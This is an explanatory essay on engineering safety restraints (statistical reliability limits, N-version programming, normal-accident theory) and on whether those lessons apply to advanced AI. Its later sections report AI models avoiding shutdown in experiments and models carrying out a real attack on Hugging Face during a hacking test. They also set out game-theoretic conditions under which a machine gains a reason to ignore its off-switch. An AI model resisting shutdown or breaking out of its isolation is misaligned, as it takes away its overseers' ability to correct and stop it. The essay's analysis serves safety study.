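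Some restraints caused harm themselves. Chernobyl's control rods increased the reactor's power, MCAS pushed two airliners into the ground, and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian during what its software treated as a safety manoeuvre. Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) described accidents that began in safety devices. A restraint that can overrule an operator can do serious damage if it acts at the wrong moment, so limiting its power is also a safeguard, as in Boeing's redesign of MCAS.

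Where there is no single safe state, a restraint can work as designed and still put the system in the wrong state. Closing the valves at Fukushima would have contained a leak, but it blocked the cooling. A driverless car that stops may protect a pedestrian or obstruct an ambulance. Weapon designers avoided this problem for severe fires only because they could accept a weapon that would never work again.

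People also remove restraints. Factory workers and the drivers of 1974 did so, as did designers and managers. AECL left the Therac-20's interlocks out of the Therac-25, Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking, and the US military gave up separate bomb cores for the sake of speed. A designer who leaves out an interlock affects every machine of that type, many more than a worker who wedges the switch on one guard.

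### What a clean record proves

Most of these restraints had a clean record before they failed, and people took this as proof that they were safe. A short calculation shows how much a clean record can prove.

Suppose a device fails with probability p each time it is needed, and that the trials are alike and independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with such a record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

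(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

If the true probability were higher than this, a clean record of that length would occur less than one time in 20. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and say that n trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure probability below about 3/n. Some of the records in the earlier cases look very different in this light:

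| Record without a failure | Highest risk compatible with it | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| 32 US nuclear weapon accidents, no nuclear explosion | About 9% per accident | Some of the weapons had no core aboard |
| About 60 trips by the driver at Lac-Mégantic, no runaway | About 5% per trip | An engine had always been left running |
| Over 100 million flights by the newest airliner generation in ten years, no fatal loss of control | About 3 in 100 million flights | An average over many types of aircraft |

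The official limit on the risk of a nuclear explosion when a weapon is involved in an accident is 1 in a million. The accident record alone is compatible with a risk of about 9 per cent, some 90,000 times higher. The record doesn't show that the risk is that high, but confidence that it is lower has to come from the physics of the components, because the absence of nuclear explosions so far is not enough to establish it.

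The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a common requirement for critical aircraft systems, testers would have to run it for 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. Running a thousand copies at once would still take about 342 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made a similar calculation for a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing ten copies should expect to wait about 114,000 years for the first failure, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

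Engineers can instead find and fix faults, then use the rate of improvement to predict future reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this soon stops helping because testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In tests of one military control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nobody can put a limit on how bad it might be. Airbus had this kind of trouble in 2025, when an update meant to extend its protections had to be withdrawn.

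Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no other information should expect after a program has run for a period without failing. Under their assumptions, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. People usually have other information, such as the skill of the company that wrote the program, but this adds less than one might hope. If a company's methods have succeeded on ten projects out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11 in 12 chance that they will succeed on the next. That is a good reason to hire the company, but it is far from enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

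One response is to avoid needing such a claim. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support that figure, which is demanding but possible. Designers had to get any further safety from separate equipment. Civil aviation's software standard relied instead on good development practice. It set no numerical limit for programming errors because its writers thought that no available method could verify one.

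### Twenty-seven programs with some of the same faults

Voting between several systems seems to offer a way round the testing problem. Suppose three programs do the same job, each gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the machine follows the majority. If the errors are independent, at least two programs will be wrong on the same run only about 3 times in a trillion. Engineers could test each program to a failure rate they can measure, then calculate the much lower rate for the voting system. They call this design N-version programming, where N is the number of versions.

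The calculation is only as good as the assumption of independence. Copies of an electronic part wear out at different times, but a program's faults come from its author's mistakes, and two authors may make the same one. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in 1984. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes how students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass 200 test cases before it ran on a million more. The researchers compared every answer with that of another program that had already been through several million tests.

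Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 cases in which at least two failed.

Some of the shared faults arose because different programmers misunderstood the same thing. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders as seen from a given point. About half of the faults affected two or more programs, and the shared ones involved students from both universities, so common teaching does not explain them.

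Programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is more likely to be a hard one, and the next program is more likely to fail on it too.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students sharply criticized the experiment. They argued that the programmers were students working without a proper development method, that the problem was too small and the testing too light, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had given different results.

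Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answer that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They say the programmers had tested their own programs before submitting them, and the 200 test cases only determined which programs entered the experiment. They also argue that UCLA's latest study counted identical faults rather than simultaneous failures, so it did not test whether the programs failed independently. Its 64-page specification, they add, prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

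The objection about students is harder to dismiss, and Knight and Leveson accept that professionals might produce different results. But they doubt that professionals' programs would share fewer failures, because the most experienced real-time programmer in their experiment also made mistakes that others made. The best answer to the critics is a repetition by a NASA-led group that included one of them. The group ran 20 programs, written at four universities with a method close to UCLA's, on 921,000 cases and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

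Voting is still useful. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on average 700 times in a million, while groups of three that voted failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overstated the system's safety roughly fortyfold. A later review, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity*, also finds clear evidence of some gain from using different versions.

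Testing whether programs fail independently brings back the original difficulty. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million. That is about a thousand times as often as independence would predict, yet a 100-year test would most likely reveal no joint failure. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new interest in the method now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. The lower cost does not make the versions' mistakes more different.

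### How airliners became so reliable

By this reasoning, nobody should be able to promise that an airliner's critical systems will fail less than once in a billion hours. Yet regulators approve aircraft on that basis, and the service record suggests that the promise is usually about right. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) tries to explain how that is possible.

Officially, engineers establish an aircraft's reliability by testing each component and using calculations about redundancy to combine the results. Downer argues that the reliability cannot really come from this process, because a test never reproduces service exactly. For instance, testers check that an engine can survive bird strikes by running it at full power and firing freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. Experts still disagree about how many birds to use, of which species and at what speed. Such doubts matter little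 for a claim of one failure in a thousand hours but a great deal for a claim of one in a billion.

Downer's explanation is that new airliners differ little from earlier ones. Manufacturers have refined the same basic design for some 70 years, and they adopted fly-by-wire controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades. The regulator can therefore judge a new model largely by how its predecessors performed. Investigators also study each accident closely, and manufacturers correct the design. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1953 and 1954, engineers learned that square-cornered windows had concentrated stress in the fuselage, a problem that pressure tests had not revealed. The lesson remained useful because later aircraft were so similar.

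This process needs an enormous amount of flying. Ten thousand airliners flying ten hours a day would take about 27 years to accumulate a billion hours. It also needs accidents to learn from. In a review of a book on airline safety, Downer notes that 1929 had 51 fatal airline accidents, and that the same rate per mile would now mean more than 7,000 a year.

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, lacked that experience. Its wings, materials, speed and altitude differed from those of other airliners, and only 14 entered service. It made only about 50,000 flights in 27 years, while the Boeing 737 made some 232 million in the same period. Even if Concorde had never crashed, the rule of three would have shown only that its risk was below 60 fatal crashes per million flights. Many people remember it as very safe because it had only one fatal crash, but that is a rate of 20 per million flights. Although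 one crash is too few for a precise estimate, it fits Downer's view that regulators could not have known how reliable the aircraft was.

Reactors have the same problem on a larger scale. They have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, or roughly 175 million hours, spread over many designs. Downer concludes that reactor safety actually depends on tests and calculations, whereas aviation safety only appears to, and that the safety record of airliners is therefore no reason to trust the figures for reactors.

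The airliner cases support most of this argument but complicate it. Envelope protection was a large change when the A320 introduced it to airliners, and fatal losses of control fell steeply afterwards. Downer could reply that fly-by-wire had already proved reliable in military service. The 737 MAX was the latest version of a design from the 1960s, yet a modest-looking change to its software led to two crashes. A long record is good evidence of safety only if the parts that matter for safety stay the same, and someone has to judge which parts those are.

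In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer adds that regulators cannot fully define a "light modification", and that much therefore depends on the manufacturer's culture. Downer wrote the article after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, apparently because nobody had fitted its bolts. Downer finds the missing bolts more worrying than a subtle fault, because ordinary checks should catch them. Downer acknowledges that this is only one incident, but takes it, together with the MAX crashes, as a sign that Boeing has become less willing to pay for caution.

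### Whether accidents are inevitable

Learning from accidents is tolerable only if the accidents are small enough, and Perrow thought that for some technologies they were not. In the theory he developed after Three Mile Island, a system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators do not foresee. It has tight coupling if one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, even if everyone is careful. He called this a normal accident because it follows from the nature of the system.

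On this view, more restraints may not help, because they add parts and interactions. They can also encourage people to take risks. Managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather in 1986 partly because they trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first did not, and both failed. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Perrow (2011) concluded that some systems "are just too dangerous to exist".

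The theory is hard to test because it is unclear which accidents count. That article's abstract presents Fukushima as an example of the cascading disasters that normal accidents produce. But in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, Perrow writes that neither Fukushima nor Chernobyl was a normal accident, since the term applies only when everyone has tried hard to be safe. Investigators can find some carelessness behind almost any disaster, so few accidents meet a strict reading of that condition.

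A group of researchers in California, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, started from the opposite observation, that some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. According to Stanford University Press' *Chapter 1 for Organizing for Reliability*, they were partly interested in groups that cannot learn by trial and error because "the first error was the last trial". They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and called such groups high-reliability organisations. Their members worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations and let the people with the most relevant knowledge decide, even if that means departing from a rule.

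Front-line workers' knowledge has a mixed record in the eight cases. A hospital physicist and an operator reproduced the Therac-25's fault after the manufacturer's engineers had failed to. But German machine operators who worked with disabled guards rated the danger far lower than inspectors did. Experience is a much better guide to weekly events than to those that happen once in a career.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both schools. Perrow rated aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, so by his theory they should have many accidents, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He put manufacturing among the safer industries, although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred how complex an industry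 was from how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

The airliners are a strong counterexample to Perrow's account because they have made so many flights. The weapons are a weak one, because thirty-two accidents are too few to tell whether the design is very safe or whether it is moderately dangerous and we have been lucky. The near miss at Goldsboro also fits Perrow's account at least as well as it fits his critics'.

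Leveson and colleagues object that the high-reliability school's examples were easier than they looked. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. The carriers were operating in peacetime and could delay or divert aircraft. These systems were safe partly because designers had made them loosely coupled, so their success is little evidence of what good habits could achieve in a tightly coupled one.

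In this view, both schools treat complexity and coupling as facts about an industry, when engineers largely choose them. Two reactors can differ greatly in how their parts interact. The AP1000, for example, has its heat exchanger inside the containment, so it does not need the valves that caused the conflict at Fukushima. Leveson and colleagues accept Perrow's doubts about redundancy but answer that redundancy is among the least effective ways to make a system safe. Removing the hazard comes first, as it did for Kletz, and often simplifies the design. The obstacle is usually cost or performance, since loosely coupled systems tend to be less efficient.

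Leveson's alternative, the systems approach, treats safety as a problem of control. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system of reliable components can still be unsafe. The train at Lac-Mégantic would still have run away if all its brake valves had been working. Analysts using Leveson's method therefore start with the accidents they want to prevent and map everyone and everything that can influence them, from software and operators to managers and regulators. For each command one part of this structure gives another, they ask whether harm could follow if the command is not given, is given at all, comes too early or too late, or lasts too short or too long a time.

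For Chernobyl, the second question is when inserting the rods could be dangerous, and engineers had known the answer since 1983. For Cruise, it is when pulling over could be dangerous. Answering that does not require predicting the particular errors the software made that night. However, analysts using this method find only the dangers they recognise when they ask the questions, and somebody still has to act on the answers. The method also gives no failure rate, so a regulator cannot use it to check whether a machine meets a target of one failure in a billion hours.

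## Whether the engineering record carries over to advanced AI

Leveson's method gives no failure rate, but this matters less for AI because nobody can calculate a meaningful one. The usual way to calculate risk is to list everything that could go wrong, multiply how often each event happens by the harm it does, and add up the results. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) argues that this is impractical for language models because nobody can list all the events, there is little data on how often they happen, and attackers adapt to defences.

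Engineers often manage without such numbers. For example, they make a lift much stronger than its normal load requires, so they needn't predict exactly how people will overload it. Gutfraind and Bier draw on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies like this from engineering, medicine and other fields. In an earlier project to stop a language model from making things up, reviewers judged 15 per cent of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. The catalogue is therefore a good source of ideas, though even promising ones may fail in practice.

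### Safe systems with unreliable parts

The main argument for applying the older record to AI is that a safe system can contain an unreliable part, as long as its designers expect that part to fail. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) develops this argument from Leveson's work. Training can make bad outputs less likely but cannot rule them out, so designers should concentrate on what happens after a bad output occurs.

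Dobbe's example is a Dutch scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on software that scored people for risk. Many families fell into debt and some lost their homes. The designers made no allowance for what a false accusation would do to a family and provided no proper way to contest one. A working appeals process would have prevented much of the harm even if the software had been no more accurate.

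Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, argue for defence in depth. Industries that rely on it tend to have complex systems, failures with serious consequences and threats that are hard to predict, and advanced AI shares these features. They cite Goldsboro as a warning against relying on a single layer of protection, but the bomb there had several layers, and one accident defeated all but one of them. AI's resemblance to these industries shows that it needs several layers, but not that those layers will work.

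Reactors and bombs also differ from AI in ways that affect how people can control them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. These works commonly note that AI changes quickly, that private companies develop most of it, and that inspectors cannot track software as they track uranium. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when a nuclear policy would not work for AI. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies had got past the Manhattan Project's security, and concluded that AI developers should not trust secrecy to keep their rivals behind while they put off safety research until the last moment. This is a fair defence of using nuclear history as a source of warnings, but it gives much less support to the idea that a restraint that worked on a reactor will work on an AI model.

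### Lessons about organisations

Some lessons concern the people who build a machine, and these may carry over more easily because AI companies have managers, deadlines and investors like any others. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that most great industrial disasters came from hazards that somebody already knew about. (AUC is a common measure of how accurately a model sorts cases.) They identify six organisational failures that they also see in AI development:

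| Failure | Earlier example | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimating risk | Space shuttle Challenger | Treating good test scores as proof of safety |
| Rewarding growth over safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers who cannot block a release |
| Constant rush | USS Scorpion, a submarine lost after the Navy cut short its overhaul | Rapid releases justified by an "AI race" |
| Suppressing bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Sending research on harms to lawyers and publicists |
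| Assuming that safe parts make a safe system | Chernobyl | Leaving safety to filters and similar add-ons |
| Blaming the operator | Uber's crash in Tempe | Adding a human reviewer who takes the blame |

Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. Interest rates rose, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years after the test.

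Kroll and colleagues also describe software that American health providers used to pick out patients who needed extra care. It estimated how ill patients were from their past medical costs. Black patients tended to spend less than white patients with the same conditions, so the software underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that using costs as the measure would cause it, and more accurate cost predictions would not have helped.

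To show that software companies can learn such lessons, Kroll and colleagues point to site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Managers agree in advance on how much failure they will accept. A service that must work 99.9 per cent of the time, for instance, may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that allowance, new features have to wait. The rule helps engineers resist pressure to release because managers have already accepted it.

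The precedent has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. Outages are frequent enough to be counted and small enough to survive, and the company itself loses money from them. If most of the harm falls on other people, the company has less reason to restrain itself, and regulators may have to impose the restraints.

The six failures are plausible, but almost all the evidence for them comes from organisations that had disasters. Many companies rush or reward growth without having a disaster, and the paper does not count them, so it cannot show how much each failure adds to the risk. The pauses of 2026 also show that AI developers sometimes accept delay for safety, although OpenAI's pauses mostly followed failures.

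### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe, laid out so that other people can challenge it. It starts with a claim about the system, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For an AI training run, the main claim might be that the model cannot affect any computer outside its isolated environment. The smaller claims could be that the network has no route to the outside, that the model cannot break out of its virtual machine, and that monitors would detect and stop an escape in time. The evidence might be an inspection of the network, attacks by skilled testers and timed drills of the emergency stop.

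None of these protections has to be perfect, but the developer must state the assumptions behind the case, such as that the model is no better at hacking than the testers were. If a later model is better, the developer has to make the case again. Stating assumptions might have helped the railway at Lac-Mégantic, because somebody would have had to write down that a parked train was safe only while an engine was running.

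A bad safety case can be worse than none. AECL's analysis of the Therac-25 was also a structured argument, but it left out software errors, and the company then used its conclusions to reassure hospitals. Kroll and colleagues recommend having critics inside the organisation, who can help, but only if they have influence. In experiments where researchers appointed a team member to argue the other side, the dissent had little effect when colleagues saw it as a formality. Before Challenger's last launch, a few engineers warned repeatedly about the cold, but pressures at both NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch.

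Safety cases are also hard to make for rare catastrophes. Some of the works Hatz reviewed propose requiring AI developers to show that certain risks are below a set limit, as operators of nuclear plants must. Testing alone cannot show that a risk is below a very low limit, as nuclear weapon designers found. A developer can avoid this problem by showing that a model is unable to do the dangerous thing. That was easy for early chatbots, which could not break out of even a badly built sandbox. OpenAI could no longer make this argument about Astra in September 2026, when it judged that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws.

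### What reliable engineering requires

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that engineers could make such a case for advanced AI. From 2015 to 2021 he was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe spacecraft. His essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* replies to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticised AI safety researchers for rejecting other engineering fields' practices and had called for specifications hundreds of pages long.

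Byrnes says that reliable engineering needs a specification of what the device should do in every situation that matters. A sensor's specification, for instance, states what it must measure, how often it must report, and how much error is allowed. Engineers also need a model that predicts the device's performance from the properties of its parts. Finally, they need tests that match the conditions of use and produce plenty of measurements. If the measurements differ from the predictions, the model has left something out.

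He thinks advanced AI lacks all of this. Suppose a company wants an AI that can found and run a business as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody could have written a specification for that in 1994, because nobody knew how to run a cloud computing business. The AI would be valuable because it could work out things its owners had not. Nobody can predict its behaviour from the numbers inside it either, or safely test it in the world it will help to create.

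One objection is that designers need to specify only what the AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that a capable AI could find loopholes in any list of prohibitions. Byrnes adds that an AI that reliably followed the spirit of the rules would need only the rule "don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI would follow that rule either. A commenter on the essay suggests using Leveson's approach instead, which starts from the accidents designers want to prevent. For example, if lightning must not strike a device, the device should never be outdoors in a thunderstorm.

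The older cases partly support the commenter, because a restraint can have a much shorter specification than the machine it protects. Otis's catch had to stop a platform when the rope went slack, whatever the platform was carrying. OpenAI's Control Room has to refuse output to a stopped job, regardless of what the job was doing. Such rules don't require understanding the AI's plans. But they mostly work by cutting the AI off, and an AI that runs a business has to send messages, spend money and sign contracts. Telling a harmful contract from a good one takes judgement, so Byrnes's difficulty still applies to most of what people want advanced AI to do.

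Another commenter proposes aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of attack 99.99 per cent of the time. Byrnes answers that this is like making a car safe on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. A system can be very reliable in familiar conditions and fail in new ones. Waymo's cars had an excellent record on city streets but drove into closed freeway lanes. This supports Byrnes's point, although Waymo could keep its cars off freeways while it worked on the problem.

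A third suggestion is to have AIs check one another, since companies will run many at once. If 99.9 per cent of them behave well, they could check the rest, much as institutions function despite some dishonest employees. But this works only if the AIs have different faults. Even Knight and Leveson's separately written programs shared many faults, and copies of one model would share nearly all of theirs.

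### Only one try

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that people will get only one try at controlling an AI much more capable than they are. Developers can learn from failures while the AI is too weak to overpower humanity. Once it is strong enough, a failure would leave nobody to learn from it, and earlier tests may not apply because they involved a weaker system. If this is right, developers of the most dangerous AI cannot count on the process that made airliners reliable, because that process depended on people surviving accidents and learning from them.

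Byrnes makes a similar point but adds a more hopeful example. The Parker Solar Probe's sensor had to work on its first trip through the Sun's outer atmosphere, and it did. Engineers had tested it separately against heat, radiation and other stresses, and understood it well enough to predict how it would handle them combined. Nuclear weapon designers likewise could not test every accident, so they relied on the melting points of materials. Both successes required a deep understanding of the technology, which Byrnes says we lack for AI.

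Many people expect AI to improve gradually, which would give developers a long series of smaller tries. For example, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was serious but survivable, and OpenAI rebuilt its network controls afterwards. Byrnes doubts that such steps are small enough. He says that testing a nuclear bomb a tenth of the size would not settle whether a large one would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists in the 1940s settled that question by calculation, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI.

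Both sides may be partly right, because some engineering lessons stay useful longer than others. Downer's explanation of airline safety depends on new aircraft closely resembling old ones, whereas a new AI model can have abilities its predecessor lacked only months before. Lessons about a model's behaviour may therefore go out of date quickly. Lessons about network barriers, permissions and emergency stops should last longer, but these safeguards could still fail against an AI that is better at finding gaps. The one-try argument concerns such an AI and assumes it could do irreversible damage before anyone stopped it, which is more plausible for an AI running on many companies' computers than for one confined to a single building.

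### Whether the restraints on AI fail together

Defence in depth could still control an AI that nobody fully understands, provided that its layers fail for different reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safety techniques that each fail one time in 10. All ten fail together one time in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but one time in 10 if they always fail together. Even if only a tenth of each technique's failures came from a shared cause, that cause would defeat all ten about one time in 100.

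Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making models behave as intended. Two train a model on feedback, one using feedback from people and the other from another AI. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor teaches a more capable model. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the results. Representation engineering changes the patterns of activity inside a model that are associated with traits such as dishonesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and answers questions but does not pursue its own goals.

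They then asked which of seven conditions could make each technique fail:

| Condition | Techniques at risk, of seven | Techniques not at risk, or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves differently outside training | 6 | Scientist AI |
| The model learns early to feign good behaviour | 5 | Debate, Scientist AI |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | 5 | Representation engineering, iterated amplification |
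| Narrow training on a bad task makes the model behave badly in general | 4 | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | 4 | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AIs collude | 4 | Human feedback, representation engineering; Scientist AI unclear |
| Developers will not accept the cost | 2 | All others; debate unclear |

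Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training take the fewest resources to use, but they share nearly all their weaknesses, so combining them may achieve little. Scientist AI avoids most of the weaknesses, but developers may reject it because it would probably be much less capable. Factory guards likewise did nothing when people refused to use them. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which share only the first weakness in the table. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

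These are judgements, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. A condition that could make two techniques fail would not necessarily make both fail at the same time. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and similar outside controls, which they consider promising because these controls work differently.

Anthropic's filter test gives some support to that hope. The filters stopped about 95 per cent of the dangerous prompts that refusal training had missed. If both layers had failed on the same prompts, the filters would have stopped almost none of these. The test used computer-written prompts, though, and a skilled attacker would look for a prompt that defeats both layers.

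OpenAI's failures in 2026 show how layers of protection can disappear together for reasons that have little to do with how they work. Before the Hugging Face attack, the company had deliberately reduced its models' other safeguards, and its monitoring was incomplete. It was therefore relying mainly on isolation while the models were using their full abilities against computer systems. A developer's decision can be a common cause of failure across layers, which a table of techniques will not show.

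### Why a machine might leave its off-switch alone

In a 1951 radio lecture, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". People can still switch off the hardware that AI runs on, so every AI system seems to have a safe state, provided the system does not prevent the shutdown. Brakes and relief valves never had to restrain a machine that could plan around them. A robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it after someone switches it off, so avoiding the switch could help it do its job even if nobody gave it a goal of staying on.

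In the early 2010s, Yampolskiy and Fox argued in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* that rules and confinement would fail against a machine more intelligent than the people controlling it. They wanted engineers to give machines goals that favour people, and regarded confinement as a useful stopgap until engineers could do so.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine's own goals would give it a reason to keep its off-switch working. The machine aims to do what a person values but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

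Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and being switched off is worth 0. The person knows which value is correct, but the machine does not. If the person always judges correctly, the expected values are:

Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Waiting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is worth more because the person blocks the action when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a person who always judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

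People make mistakes, however. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to cover any rate of error. If the person errs with probability e, they sometimes stop a good action and sometimes allow a bad one:

Waiting: 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e, the chance that the person is wrong, is below one third. If e is higher than that, the machine does better by ignoring the person.

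The limit falls quickly as the machine becomes more certain. With the same payoffs, the formula gives:

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% |

A completely certain machine has no reason to wait for anyone who ever makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a different model. This is worrying for advanced AI, because greater ability could make a machine more confident and its plans harder for people to judge.

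A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child turn it off on the road. Designers also can't solve the problem by making every machine extremely uncertain about what people want, because a machine that has no idea is of little use. In the researchers' simulations, this loss of usefulness grew as the machine had more actions to choose from.

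### When the reason to wait disappears

The result depends on the machine having the right beliefs. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a programming mistake in the machine's account of what people value can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the example above, suppose a programmer enters the possible harm as −2 instead of −20. The machine now calculates that acting is worth 7.6, and that waiting is worth less than acting once the person errs more than about 5 per cent of the time. The real danger has not changed, but the machine has much less reason to let anyone prevent it. Overestimating how often people make mistakes would have a similar effect.

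Even a person who reasons perfectly may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes a machine that has a program for deleting files and knows whether the program suits an old or a new operating system. Only the user knows which system the computer runs. The new program would crash an old computer, so a user with an old system who cannot see which program the machine has should refuse to let it run. But that would also block an old program that would have worked. The best plan for both is for the machine to ask before running the new program and to run the old one without asking. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine of this general kind will accept shutdown under certain conditions. One condition, which would be hard to meet outside a laboratory, is that the machine knows everything the person has observed.

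Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap. In their game, the machine can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision about the switch. If it could find out another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

A more basic objection is that the machine in the game already has the goal of serving the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that giving an AI this goal is a difficult unsolved problem. If the machine is pursuing something else, a person's decision to switch it off gives it no useful information about that goal, so it has no reason to wait for the decision. The game therefore shows why a well-designed machine might accept a restraint, but not how to restrain a badly designed one, which is the kind people most need to restrain.

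It is also uncertain how strongly real AI systems would resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that staying on may help with one goal but conflict with others, such as respecting people's wishes. A catastrophe would also set back many final goals, giving machines with those goals a reason to avoid causing one. He thinks the claim that AI would resist shutdown despite these reasons needs more assumptions and evidence than its supporters have provided.

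Thorstad examines an experiment in which researchers gave 13 models a series of maths problems, then told them that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When told to allow the shutdown, o3 avoided it 2 per cent of the time and GPT-5 never did, but Grok 4 still did so 72 per cent of the time. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions, and nothing important was at stake in the experiment.

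The Hugging Face attack, a month after Thorstad's paper, caused real damage. OpenAI's models carried it out while taking a hacking test, so it isn't evidence that they were trying to preserve themselves. But a barrier has to withstand an AI that works against it, whether to protect itself or only to finish a task.

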